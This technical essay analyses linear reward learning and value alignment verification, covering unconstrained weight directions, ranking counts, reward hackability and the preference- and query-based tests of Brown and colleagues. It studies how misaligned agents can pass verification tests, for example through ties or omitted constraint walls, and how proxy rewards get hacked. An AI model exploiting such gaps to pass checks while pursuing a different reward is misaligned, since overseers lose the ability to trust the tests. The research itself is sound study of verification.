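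Some unconstrained directions are harmless. For example, moving weight between two copies of a feature leaves the reward unchanged. The direction (1, 9, 7) does change the reward, but the change can't be detected on the robot's floor. On a second floor, the robot might choose between three dry white cells, with counts (3, 0, 0), and a shortcut over one dry white cell and one wet grey cell, with counts (1, 1, 1). The owner values these at −3 and −6. The agent with weights (0, 5, 6) values them at 0 and 11, so it takes the shortcut, which is 3 worse for the owner.

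*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen whenever the second environment has a feature-count difference outside the span of those in the first. Some weights then fit every possible demonstration, comparison and correction from the first environment but fail in the second. The proof starts at the true weights and moves along an unconstrained direction until a choice in the second environment flips. On the robot's second floor, the owner prefers the dry path by 3. Adding t times (1, 9, 7) to the true weights lowers the agent's preference for that path by 14t, so the choice flips once t exceeds 3/14. Further data from the first floor can't rule these weights out.

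Even when k is fixed, the layout of an environment affects which rewards fit the feedback. Larian and colleagues compare two grids with the same two features, white and grey. Every reward that fits all feedback from the first grid also fits all feedback from the second, but the reverse isn't true. A teacher who used only the second grid could therefore leave the learner with a reward that doesn't transfer to the first.

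In the gridworld that Brown and colleagues use to illustrate their tests, the robot gets a reward of 50 for reaching a green goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each cell of blue water. Two preference queries are enough to verify any robot's alignment in this gridworld, but they give only two inequalities on three reward weights, so here too at least one direction is unconstrained. A robot that passes is aligned in this gridworld but could be misaligned in one with a different layout.

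A designer can also choose features so fine that no behaviour could constrain all their weights. The finest choice gives each state-action pair its own feature, so k equals |S||A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) shows that the feature counts of policies then vary in only |S|(|A| − 1) directions. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 weights, but policies differ in only 300 directions. The other 100 directions stay unconstrained however much of the agent's behaviour an observer sees.

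### How many behaviours can be uniquely best

With one feature, a positive weight makes the highest count optimal and a negative weight makes the lowest count optimal, so at most two feature-count outcomes can be uniquely optimal. With two features there is no fixed limit, because a designer can place any number of points on a circle. Each point is then a corner of their convex hull, and so is uniquely optimal for some choice of weights.

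Adding features can still make an alternative uniquely best under some rewards when it was never uniquely best before. Suppose the robot has a fourth route, a dry detour over five white cells. With two features, its counts are (5, 0), which lie on the line between the long route at (3, 0) and waiting at (10, 0). If delay is bad, the long route beats the detour; if delay is good, waiting beats it; and if delay doesn't matter, all three tie.

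The wet feature moves the detour off that line, because the detour is dry and the long route isn't. An owner who minds water more, with weights (−1, −5, −3), values the short and long routes at −6 each, the detour at −5 and waiting at −10, so the detour is now best. The table gives each route's share of all weight directions, rounded to one decimal place.

| Route | With white and grey | With white, grey and wet |
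|---|---|---|
| Short | 44.4% | 40.9% |
| Long | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| Wait | 48.2% | 46.6% |
| Dry detour | 0% | 1.5% |

The corners' cones together cover every direction, so their average share is one divided by the number of corners. In this example, the average falls from a third to a quarter, but the long route's share rises. The average is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to be aligned with a particular person.

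The share falls quickly when each feature comes with its own decision. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean and gets a separate reward for each room. They assume that these rewards are never negative. If we also allow negative rewards, for rooms that the owner wants left alone, the robot cleans exactly the rooms with positive weights. With k rooms there are 2ᵏ possible choices, and each is best for an equal share of directions. The share is 1/8 for three rooms, 1/1,024 for ten and less than one in a million for twenty. No direction is unconstrained, because every weight decides whether the robot cleans a room. (Random sampling would almost never find such a small region, a difficulty that Brown and Niekum raise about volume estimates in high dimensions.)

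### How many rankings a linear reward can produce

People often compare trajectories that are not the best available, so the number of complete rankings that linear rewards can produce also matters. In *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, Cover (1967) counted these rankings for an art judge who scores each painting by a weighted sum of its attributes. The attributes correspond to features and the paintings to trajectories.

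Let Q(N, k) be the number of rankings, without ties, that k weights can produce for N trajectories in general position, which means that their feature counts have no special alignment. Cover's recursion is

Q(N + 1, k) = Q(N, k) + N·Q(N, k − 1).

The recursion starts from Q(N, 1) = 2, because a single weight can only rank the trajectories in one order or its reverse, and from Q(2, k) = 2, because two trajectories have only two rankings.

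The recursion comes from counting the cones that a new trajectory adds. The weights under which two trajectories tie form a hyperplane through the origin, and the hyperplanes for all pairs divide weight space into one cone per ranking. A new trajectory adds N hyperplanes, one for each old trajectory. Each new hyperplane has k − 1 dimensions, and the old hyperplanes cut it into Q(N, k − 1) pieces, each of which splits one old cone in two. Two new hyperplanes can't cross inside an old cone, because if the new trajectory ties with both A and B, then A and B tie with each other and the weights lie on an old hyperplane.

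For five trajectories, this gives 12 + 4 × 2 = 20 rankings with two features and 24 + 4 × 12 = 72 with three. Smith (2014) tabulates the numbers for more trajectories, and sequence A087644 in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the same numbers halved.

| Trajectories | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 | 120 |
| 10 | 2 | 90 | 1,742 | 18,990 | 3,628,800 |

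Once the number of features k reaches N − 1, a linear reward can produce every ranking of N trajectories in general position. With four features, some linear reward fits any ranking a person gives of five such trajectories, so the ranking can't show that the person's reward isn't linear in those features. With two features, linear rewards can produce only 20 of the 120 possible rankings, and any of the other 100 would show that the person's reward isn't linear in those two features, provided the person made no mistakes. That share shrinks as trajectories are added, and for ten trajectories, two features allow only 90 of the more than 3.6 million rankings.

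Real trajectories often produce fewer rankings than the table shows. Cover defines general position to mean that no three points lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on, but this is too weak for his count. The corners of a square satisfy it, but opposite sides are parallel, so any weights that tie the two corners on one side also tie the two on the opposite side. This leaves eight rankings instead of twelve. In the plane, the count requires the line through each pair of points to have a different slope. Edelman's *Ordering points by linear functionals* calls this "slope-general position".

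Parallel differences are common on grids, where feature counts without discounting are whole numbers. For example, with two features, three of the four routes lie on one line, so linear rewards can produce only 8 of the 24 possible rankings. In all 8, the detour ranks between the long route and waiting. Adding the wet feature makes all 24 rankings possible.

The reduction can be large. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in Rd*, cite Ungar's theorem that the lines through pairs of n points in the plane, not all on one line, have at least n − 1 different slopes. Each slope accounts for two rankings, so five such trajectories can allow as few as 8 rankings instead of 20, as when they lie at the corners and centre of a square. Smith argues that no arrangement of points can exceed Cover's numbers, so the table gives upper limits for any set of trajectories.

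### How many walls the region has

With two features, a full-dimensional aligned region is a wedge, so at most two inequalities define it and the rest are redundant. This is why two inequalities were enough for Brown and Niekum's six-cell grid. A lower-dimensional consistent reward set can need three. For example, the weights that fit an even mixture of the short and long routes form a single ray. Two inequalities confine them to a line, and a third restricts them to one half of that line.

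From three features on, k alone sets no upper limit. Imagine an agent that chooses between one option with features (0, 0, 1) and a thousand others with features (cos θ, sin θ, 0), where the angles θ are evenly spaced around a circle. The person's weights are (0, 0, 1), so the first option is best. An aligned agent must satisfy

w′₃ > w′₁ cos θ + w′₂ sin θ

for each of the thousand angles. None of these inequalities is redundant, because for each rival there are weights under which it is the only one that beats the first option. The region is a cone with a thousand flat sides, although the reward has only three weights. What does limit the number of walls is the number of alternatives that the person's policy rejects.

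If a region has no unconstrained direction, the minimum number of walls does grow with k. It needs at least k walls, because a matrix with fewer than k rows can't have rank k. The cleaning robot's region has exactly k walls, one for the sign of each weight. If some directions are unconstrained, rank(Δ) walls can be enough. In the example of the three routes, two walls bound a region in three dimensions.

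Even when no direction is unconstrained, the agent's weights may be very different from the person's. The dry detour adds the row (−2, 0, 1) to the robot's constraint matrix, which brings its rank to 3. The agent with weights (0, 5, 6) still passes, with scores of 1, 6 and 6. The new constraint limits how far the weights can move in the direction (−1, −9, −7), because the detour eventually becomes best, but they can still move any distance in the opposite direction. Limiting that movement too requires another alternative, such as a route through a wet grey cell. The number of constraints and which of them are redundant also affect how many questions a test needs.

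### Agreeing on the best policy or on the whole ranking

A stricter condition than alignment requires the agent to rank all the alternatives in the same order as the person. With white and grey as the only features, 7.4 per cent of directions make the long route best, but 5.6 per cent also put the short route above waiting, as the owner does. Larian and colleagues prove that complete comparisons leave a smaller region than optimal demonstrations do whenever at least one comparison between trajectories doesn't already follow from the demonstrations.

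If the agent must also rank random mixtures of routes correctly, the set of aligned rewards shrinks to almost nothing. The agent with weights (−2, −5) takes the long route and ranks the three routes in the same order as the owner, whose weights are (−1, −4). But they disagree about a policy that takes the long route with probability 6/7 and waits otherwise. This mixture enters four white cells on average, so the owner values it at −4 and prefers it to the short route, at −5. The agent values the mixture at −8 and prefers the short route, at −7.

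The same kind of disagreement arises for any two weight vectors w and w′ that point in different directions, as long as feature counts can vary in every direction. If d = w/‖w‖ − w′/‖w′‖, a small step along d increases the value under w and decreases it under w′. When one policy's feature counts lie in the interior of the reachable region, another policy's counts lie a small step away along d, and the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. So only positive multiples of w rank all policies as w does.

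If feature counts don't vary in some direction, alignment doesn't constrain the weights in that direction. With the wet feature and the original three routes, the agent with weights (0, 5, 6) agrees with the owner about every mixture, because the difference in value between any two mixtures is the same for both.

Skalse and colleagues study this stricter kind of agreement because training passes through many imperfect policies before it reaches a good one, if it ever does. They ask whether optimising a proxy reward could lower the true reward along the way. Two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that they rank in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

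Their Theorem 1 concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, meaning that some policy in the set stays in it when its action probabilities change slightly in any way. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, they must rank all its policies identically, unless one reward gives every policy the same value. The theorem holds for every finite environment with rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It covers the set of all policies, the set of policies within some ε > 0 of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies.

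However, the disagreements near the best policy can be very small. Suppose one robot takes the short route once in a hundred runs and another waits once in a thousand, and both take the long route otherwise. The owner loses an average of 0.02 per run with the first robot and 0.007 with the second, so prefers the second. The agent with weights (−2, −5) would lose 0.01 with the first and 0.014 with the second, so it prefers the first. This makes the pair of rewards hackable, even though the owner loses little either way and both rewards have the same best policy.

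There is more room for unhackable proxies if the set of policies is finite, as it is when the robot may use only deterministic policies. Theorem 2 shows that, as long as at least two policies have different counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. The proof gradually turns the true reward towards one that reverses some preference. Just before the reversal, the two policies tie, and a tie doesn't count as hacking.

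Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with the cleaning robot. If all three rooms are worth 1 to the owner, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that values the rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if they are 1, 1.5 and 3. With the second set of values, the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together, but the proxy ranks cleaning those two rooms above cleaning the kitchen.

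They also look for simplifications, which are proxies that differ from the true reward only by turning some of its strict preferences into ties. Each existing tie must remain, which gives an equation that the new reward must satisfy. Theorem 3 shows that a simplification exists exactly when these equations together leave at least two dimensions free. In an example with two states and two actions, rewards can produce 12 of the 24 rankings of the four deterministic policies. This matches Cover's number for four points in two dimensions, and the policies' counts can also vary in two dimensions.

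An unhackable proxy isn't necessarily aligned. The weights (−1, −2) don't strictly reverse the owner's ranking of any two of the three routes, so the proxy is unhackable, but the short and long routes tie and the robot may take the wrong one. An aligned proxy can also be hackable. The weights (−1, −10) make the long route best, so the robot is aligned, but they rank waiting above the short route, which reverses the owner's order and makes the proxy hackable.

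Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend training policies on such rewards in a controlled setting and checking them before deployment. They acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because a policy with a high true reward and a low proxy reward counts as evidence of hackability even though training on the proxy would probably never find it. Hackability means only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, which doesn't guarantee that optimisation will cause harm. For alignment, the theorem's main lesson is that requiring agreement on every policy rules out many agents that would behave exactly as the person wants.

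Later work has used a more forgiving threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. It defines hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Leaving the correlation requirement aside, suppose the base policy chooses among the three original routes at random. With white and grey as the only features, this policy is worth −6 to the owner on average. A robot that waits is hacking, because it gets −10. A robot that takes the short route gets −5, so it isn't hacking, even though the long route would have been better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that the optimal policy for its repaired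 reward does at least as well as the reference policy.

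## How many questions does it take to verify alignment?

The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask. If the agent reveals its k weights, one question is enough. If it only reports which of two trajectories it prefers, the tester needs one question for each facet of the aligned reward polytope. If the tester can only see which actions the agent takes, no number of questions gives certainty.

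In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown and colleagues work out these cases and compare the goal to a driving test. An examiner wants a short list of questions that separates good drivers from bad ones, regardless of how they learned to drive.

### Building the test

The tester knows the person's weights and the environment, and proceeds in five steps:

1. Solve for the person's optimal policy.
2. Compute the feature counts μ(s, a) of every action in every state under that policy.
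3. Form the constraint matrix Δ, with one row for each pair of an optimal and a suboptimal action.
4. Delete duplicate and redundant rows.
5. Question the agent to find out whether every remaining entry of Δw′ is positive.

The first four steps don't involve the agent, so the tester can do them once and give the same test to any number of agents. But they take a lot of computation. A 128 by 128 grid with four actions has three rows per state, or 49,152 rows before any deletions.

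The test assumes that the agent optimises its reward, that this reward is linear in the same features as the person's, and that the agent answers truthfully. The problem with ties also applies here and can let a misaligned agent pass.

### Checking whether a row is redundant

Suppose the robot's floor has a diagonal route over two white and two grey cells, in addition to the short route, the long route and waiting. With white and grey as the only features, Δ has three rows:

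- long minus short: (2, −1)
- long minus wait: (−7, 0)
- long minus diagonal: (1, −2)

Linear programming, a standard method for finding the lowest value of a weighted sum under linear inequalities, can check each row. The tester removes the row from the list and finds the lowest score it could have while the scores of all other rows stay at zero or above. If that lowest score is negative, the row excludes some agents that the others let through, so it has to stay. Otherwise it is redundant. (The tester also limits each weight to between −1 and 1, because otherwise a negative score could fall without end.)

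For the diagonal route, the tester minimises w₁ − 2w₂ subject to 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0 and −7w₁ ≥ 0. The second condition requires w₁ to be at most 0, and the first requires w₂ to be at most 2w₁. So w₁ − 2w₂ is at least w₁ − 4w₁ = −3w₁, which can't be negative. The row is redundant and the tester can delete it, because any agent that prefers the long route to both the short route and waiting also prefers it to the diagonal.

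The other two rows have to stay. Without the row for the short route, the weights (−1, 1) would pass, even though they reward grey cells, and without the row for waiting, (1, −1) would pass, even though they reward delay.

The tester has to delete redundant rows one at a time. If the floor also had the dry detour over five white cells, that detour's row would be (−2, 0), which points the same way as (−7, 0). Either row makes the other redundant, but deleting both would allow agents whose rewards favor delay to pass.

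### What the tester can ask

The tester can verify alignment with one question by asking the agent for its reward weights w′, although the answer contains k numbers. The tester then multiplies w′ by Δ and checks the signs of the results. This requires an agent that stores its reward as a list of weights and lets the tester read them.

**Rewards.** The tester can ask for the agent's reward in single states. If an agent reports −2 for a white cell and −5 for a grey one, its weights are (−2, −5). In general, the tester picks states whose feature vectors are linearly independent and solves the equations, which takes as many questions as the rank of the feature matrix Φ. The rank is at most k. If it is less than k, the answers don't determine the weights uniquely, but they do determine the agent's reward in every state and therefore the entries of Δw′. For the designer who lists fifty measurements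 for a grid of six cells, six questions are enough.

**Values.** Some agents store Q-values and no separate reward. The tester can recover the reward of a state by rearranging the rule for Q-values:

R′(s) = Q′(s, a) − γE[V′(s′)].

Finding the agent's reward for a state s takes one question about Q′(s, a) and one about the value of each possible next state. If an action can lead to at most d next states, finding k rewards takes at most k(d + 1) questions. In Brown and Niekum's six-cell grid, an agent with weights (−1, −4) and γ = 0.9 would report a value of −4.9 for moving from the grey cell to the goal, and −1 for the goal itself. Its reward for the grey cell is therefore −4.9 − 0.9(−1) = −4. The tester has to know the transition probabilities, but can ask for a next state's value just once if two states share it.

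In a preference query, the tester shows the agent two trajectories whose feature counts differ by a row of Δ and asks which is better. On the robot's floor, the tester asks the agent to compare the long route with the short one and with waiting. The agent must be allowed to call two trajectories equal. Otherwise, an agent with weights (−1, −2), which values the short and long routes equally, may pick the long route by luck and pass.

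Verifying alignment takes one preference query for each wall of the set of aligned rewards, and no choice of pairs can reduce that number. If the tester omits the query for one wall, some misaligned agent whose reward lies just beyond that wall will answer all the other queries correctly.

| What the tester asks for | Questions needed | k = 3 | k = 64 | k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
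| Rewards of states | rank(Φ), at most k | 3 | 64 | 4,096 |
| Values, with d = 4 | at most k(d + 1) | 15 | 320 | 20,480 |
| Preferences | one per wall | 3 or more | 64 or more | 4,096 or more |
| Actions | no number gives certainty | – | – | – |

The figures for reward queries apply when the features are linearly independent, and the figures for preference queries apply when no direction is unconstrained. Fewer preference queries can be enough if some directions are unconstrained, but far more may be necessary if there are many alternatives. In the three-feature example with a thousand walls, verifying an agent would take three reward queries or a thousand preference queries.

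These numbers are for an agent that passes. The tester can stop at the first wrong answer, which a misaligned agent can give on the first question. The cleaning robot with k rooms needs k preference queries, one for the sign of each weight. An agent with random signs answers each query correctly half the time, so the tester asks 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … questions on average, which is less than two for any number of rooms. The extra questions from a larger k are therefore almost entirely spent on certifying aligned agents.

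### When the tester sees only actions

An action is weaker evidence than a preference, because it shows only that the agent found nothing better at that moment. With four actions in each state, an agent with zero weights that chooses at random will give six correct answers in a row once in 4,096 attempts on average, and its next action will still be random. Even a complete list of the agent's actions can't show which ones it chose from a tie and might not choose next time.

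So the tester has to choose states that are likely to expose a misaligned agent. Brown and colleagues compare three heuristics for choosing the states in which to ask what the agent would do. The first selects critical states, where the best action is worth much more to the person than the average action. The second selects the states along the demonstrations that a machine-teaching algorithm would use to teach the person's reward. The third selects the states that produced the rows of Δ that remain after the redundancy check.

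The six-cell grid shows how the choice of states can matter. The person has weights (−1, −4), and γ is 0.9. The table gives the difference between the best action's value and the average value of all four actions.

| Cell | Best action minus average |
|---|---|
| Top middle (grey) | 1.96 |
| Bottom middle | 1.20 |
| Bottom left (below the goal) | 0.79 |
| Bottom right | 0.64 |
| Top right | 0.62 |

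With a threshold of 1, the critical-states test covers the top middle and bottom middle cells. An agent with weights (−1, −2) gives the right answer in both. But from the top right it goes straight through the grey cell, because under its weights that path is worth −3.61 and the detour −4.10. The person loses 1.31 as a result. To catch this agent, the tester has to lower the threshold below 0.62, and then the test covers every cell outside the goal.

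The two rows of Δ that matter in this grid come from the top right cell and the cell below the goal. A test based on them has two questions, and the agent with weights (−1, −2) fails one of them. The critical-states test focuses on states where mistakes lose a lot of reward on average, but the polytope's boundaries come from close decisions, where a small change in the weights changes the action.

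The two-question test isn't certain either. An agent with weights (0, −1) doesn't mind delay. In the top right cell, three of its four actions tie, and in the cell below the goal, all four tie. If it breaks ties at random, it passes the test one time in twelve.

### What "a logarithmic number of preferences" rests on

*Value Alignment Verification* also cites a result from Brown, Goo and Niekum's *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) that a logarithmic number of preferences is enough. This would greatly reduce the number of preferences needed if it held regardless of k.

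The proof starts with a finite number J₀ of wrong weight vectors and draws comparisons between trajectories at random. Each comparison rules out the weights on one side of a hyperplane, which the proof takes to be half of the wrong ones. After q comparisons, J₀/2^q are left, so it takes

q = log₂(J₀/ε)

comparisons to bring the number down to ε. A corollary puts this in percentages. To remove 99 per cent of the wrong weights takes log₂(100) = 6.6 comparisons, so seven are enough, and k doesn't appear in the formula.

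The number of comparisons depends on the number of features, k, through J₀. If each weight can take 100 values, there are about 100ᵏ candidates, and log₂(100ᵏ) is 6.64k. Reducing the expected number of wrong candidates to one takes 20 comparisons for k = 3, 426 for k = 64 and 27,214 for k = 4,096. The number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which makes it proportional to the number of features. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method that narrows a region of linear rewards with O(n log κ) preference queries, where the dimension n also multiplies the logarithm.

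The assumption that every comparison rules out half of the remaining wrong weights is also doubtful. Brown, Goo and Niekum obtain it by supposing that the wrong weights are spread uniformly across the half-spaces, which makes them all equally easy to rule out. But weights close to the true ones are much harder to rule out. If the difference between two trajectories points in a uniformly random direction, the comparison excludes a weight vector at an angle of θ degrees from the true one with probability θ/180. This probability is one half at 90 degrees but only 1 in 180 at 1 degree, where a tester needs 827 random comparisons for a 99 per cent chance of excluding the vector.

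With two features, the weights that still fit after q random comparisons cover an average of exactly 1/(q + 1) of all directions. The halving rule also gives 1/2 for one comparison, but for seven it gives 1/128 instead of the correct 1/8. Reducing the average to 1 per cent takes 99 comparisons.

Removing 99 per cent of the directions takes 21 random comparisons with three features, but only seven with 64. However, in 64 dimensions more than 99.99 per cent of all directions are over 60 degrees from the true weights, so nearly every weight vector that remains is still very different from the person's. A test of alignment has to exclude all the misaligned weights, including those near the walls, so a percentage of volume is the wrong target. Random comparisons are useful for a rough first screening, but to be certain, the tester needs the specific question that belongs to each wall.

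### How the tests performed

Brown and colleagues tried their tests in three settings. The first was island navigation, the gridworld with the green goal and blue water. Two preference queries are enough there, while reward queries would take three.

They then generated random grids of different sizes, with different numbers of features, and gave the tests to 50 sampled agents. The tests built from Δ grew with the number of reward features, while the critical-states test grew with the size of the grid. We would expect this from the six-cell grid, because a larger grid has more states in which a mistake greatly reduces reward, but many of its rows of Δ repeat trade-offs between features that other rows cover.

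Testing on 50 random agents can miss errors, especially when k is large. If only one direction in 1,024 is aligned, as for the cleaning robot with ten rooms, the sample will usually include no aligned agents, and a test that fails every agent will then score 100 per cent. Random agents also tend to be misaligned in obvious ways, so testing on them reveals little about how a heuristic would treat an agent just outside the polytope.

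In the third setting, a simulated car on a road with other traffic, the tester started from the person's preferences between pairs of trajectories instead of the person's weights. It used each pair's difference in feature counts as a row of Δ. Collecting more than 50 preferences brought little improvement, and one test with six questions classified every agent correctly.

A misaligned agent can pass a test built this way if the preferences leave out a wall, and an aligned agent can fail it if the preferences compare two bad trajectories. For example, the aligned robot with weights (−1, −10) would fail a question about whether the short route is better than waiting.

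Brown and colleagues also ran a pilot with labels from people instead of simulated answers, and accuracy peaked at 72 per cent. This number is hard to interpret because the experimenter can't look up a real person's reward weights, as they can for a simulated person, so there was no firm record of which agents were aligned. Some of the errors may have been in the labels. The number also depends on the mix of agents. If 72 per cent of them had been misaligned, a test that failed every agent would have been just as accurate. The pilot is the only one of these experiments that used human judgement, and it gives the weakest support for the method.

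In *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) reproduced the gridworld results, consulting the original authors by email. They also gave the agents more actions and used rewards that are nonlinear in the features, and they report low error rates for these variations too.

The nonlinear results are less surprising if the person and the agent use the same nonlinear function and differ only in their weights, because the function's outputs can then serve as the features, and the reward is linear in them. A harder test would give the person a reward that no weights on the tester's features can express, such as one with an extra penalty for cells that are both wet and grey.

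### Testing for more than one environment

Each of these tests verifies an agent for only one environment, and an agent that passes on the robot's first floor can still fail on the second. A tester who knows the environments in advance can combine the rows of Δ from all of them into one matrix. The second floor, with its wet shortcut, adds the row (2, −1, −1) to the first floor's (2, −1, 1) and (−7, 0, 1). The agent with weights (0, 5, 6) scores −11 on the new row, so it fails. The three rows have rank 3, so they constrain every direction, and three preference queries verify an agent for both floors.

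Many environments will contribute redundant rows, and some won't contribute anything new. Larian and colleagues use this redundancy in a related problem, teaching a reward that works across a set of environments. Their algorithm searches for a small number of environments, then for a small number of feedback items within each. It minimises loss only on the environments in the set, because the researchers consider unseen ones very difficult to handle without assumptions.

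### The two-environment test

The tester can do better by designing the environments. Brown and colleagues prove that two designed environments are enough to verify approximate alignment across every environment with the same states and reward. The reward need not be linear, and the number of environments doesn't depend on k. In each environment, the agent reports its whole policy.

Gambles show how so few environments can be enough. Let M be the person's reward in their best state and m their reward in their worst. In every other state s, the agent has two actions. It can stay in s forever, or it can take a gamble that leads to the best state forever with probability p and to the worst state forever with probability 1 − p. If the agent's own rewards in those two states are M′ and m′, it stays exactly when

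R′(s) > pM′ + (1 − p)m′.

The discount factor drops out, because both actions give R′(s) now and differ only from the next step on.

Let r(s) = (R(s) − m)/(M − m), which puts the person's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The person is indifferent when p = r(s). In one environment the tester sets p slightly lower, at r(s) − δ, so the person would stay. In the other it is slightly higher, at r(s) + δ, so the person would gamble. An agent that makes the same choices must have a reward for s, on its own scale from m′ to M′, that lies within δ of the person's. It must also prefer the best state to the worst, because it switched to the gamble when the chance of the best state rose. (This version works if every r(s) is more than δ away from 0 and 1, since p has to be a probability.)

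In the earlier example of a robot that skids, the reward isn't linear in white, grey and wet. It ranges from −1 for dry white cells to −10 for wet grey ones. Here, each kind of cell is treated as one state, and δ is 0.05.

| State | r(s) | p in the first environment | Gamble, per step | p in the second environment | Gamble, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet white (−2) | 0.889 | 0.839 | −2.45 | 0.939 | −1.55 |
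| Dry grey (−4) | 0.667 | 0.617 | −4.45 | 0.717 | −3.55 |

The person stays in both states in the first environment and gambles in both in the second. An agent with the linear weights (−1, −4, −1) values wet grey cells at −5 and agrees with the person about the other three kinds. On a dry grey cell in the first environment, this agent values the gamble at about −2.53 per step and staying at −4. It therefore gambles and fails the test, which has detected a difference that no weights on these three features could remove.

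A tester who didn't know the person's reward would need more environments. Brown, Goo and Niekum report Amin and Singh's proof that a logarithmic number of demonstrations under different dynamics is enough to learn an unknown reward. With gambles, a learner could start at p = 0.5 and each time halve the possible range of r(s) for all states at once. Verification doesn't need this search because the tester already knows r(s) and can place one gamble on each side of it.

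The test needs only two environments, but the number of choices the agent must make grows with the number of states. Each answer is a policy, so on a 128 by 128 grid the agent makes 16,382 choices in each environment, or 32,764 altogether. If the reward is linear in 64 features, 64 reward queries would give the tester more precise information. The two-environment test is attractive when the tester can't ask for rewards or doesn't trust the features.

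Precision is also hard to achieve. In the example, δ = 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1 is 0.45 in the person's units, and by Lemma 2 of Brown and colleagues the person could still lose up to 9 at γ = 0.9. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, δ has to be about 0.0055. The agent must then respond correctly to probability changes of about half a percentage point, or a tenth of that at γ = 0.99.

The tester must also control the dynamics. In a simulator, the tester can easily add a gamble to every cell. A warehouse robot can't be given a 38.3 per cent chance of being sent to a wet grey cell forever, so it would have to answer hypothetically, and the tester would have to trust that its answers match what it would do.

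### When there is no single known reward

Every exact test above starts from a reward that the tester knows. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) cites this line of work but starts instead from a population of requirements, each with its own loss function, distribution of examples and threshold. It examines whether a system that meets the sampled requirements will also meet unseen ones from the same population. The guarantee is statistical and doesn't need one true reward, but it doesn't establish that the population captures what people want, much as the tests based on Δ don't establish that the features do.

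Exact verification may also be impossible for more general systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that computational limits rule out a general procedure for certifying alignment across open-ended conditions. It adds that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. For example, the combination of a linear reward, known features and a finite environment lets a tester stop after a fixed list of questions.

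## How much feedback does it take to learn the weights?

Learning a person's weights takes more feedback than checking an agent against weights the tester already knows. The tester can immediately ask the questions that separate aligned agents from misaligned ones, but a learner first has to find those questions. On the robot's first floor, where white and grey are the only features, the tester can verify an agent with two questions.

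Suppose a learner knows nothing about the owner's weights of (−1, −4) and can ask about any trade-off between white and grey cells. With two features, the possible directions of the weight vector span 360 degrees, and each answer can halve the remaining range.

| Question | Owner's answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|
| Is an extra white cell good or bad? | Bad | 180° |
| Is an extra grey cell good or bad? | Bad | 90° |
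| Is a grey cell worse than one white cell? | Yes | 45° |
| Is it worse than 2.41 white cells? | Yes | 22.5° |
| Is it worse than 5.03 white cells? | No | 11.25° |

After four answers, the long route is the single best route under all the remaining weights, so the learner knows what the robot should do. After the fifth, the range is 1/32 of its original size, and a guess in the middle of it is at most 5.6 degrees from the owner's direction. If the comparisons were chosen at random, it would take 31 of them to narrow the range that far on average.

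### A floor on the number of answers

A learner that asks q yes/no questions can receive at most 2^q different sequences of answers, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers, so it has at most 2^q possible final guesses. It can guarantee a guess within an angle ε of the person's weights only if every possible direction of the weights is within ε of at least one of these guesses.

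The share of directions within ε of one guess is

∫₀^ε sin^(k−2) θ dθ / ∫₀^π sin^(k−2) θ dθ,

with angles in radians. Since sin θ is at most θ, the top integral is at most ε^(k−1)/(k − 1). The bottom one is at least 1/(k − 1), because multiplying its contents by cos θ and stopping at π/2 makes it smaller and gives exactly that value. The share is therefore at most ε^(k−1). Covering all directions requires 2^q·ε^(k−1) ≥ 1, or

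q ≥ (k − 1)·log₂(1/ε).

For ε = 0.1 (5.7 degrees), the floor is about 7 answers for three features, 209 for 64 and 13,600 for 4,096. Each additional feature adds 3.3 answers. Halving ε adds k − 1 answers, one for each weight that remains free once we ignore the overall scale. The formula slightly understates the floor. With three features, the exact share of directions within ε of the true one is 0.25 per cent rather than 1 per cent, which raises the floor from 7 answers to 9.

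Other kinds of feedback can carry more or less information than a yes/no answer. Showing the best of four actions in a state carries as much information as two yes/no answers, so 64 features need at least 105 such demonstrations. If the person answers yes/no questions wrongly 10 per cent of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 of a bit (one bit is the information in a reliable yes/no answer), and the minimum for 64 features rises from 209 answers to about 394.

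The lower bound applies to learning the direction of the weights, but an agent often doesn't need to learn that much. The cleaning robot's owner can tell it which of k rooms to clean with k answers, one per room, even though these answers leave the sizes of the weights almost completely undetermined.

### Matching an expert without learning the weights

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches an expert by building a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round it finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin. It then adds the optimal policy for those weights to the list. It stops when the margin is at most ε, because then, for any weights the expert might have, some policy on the list does nearly as well as the expert.

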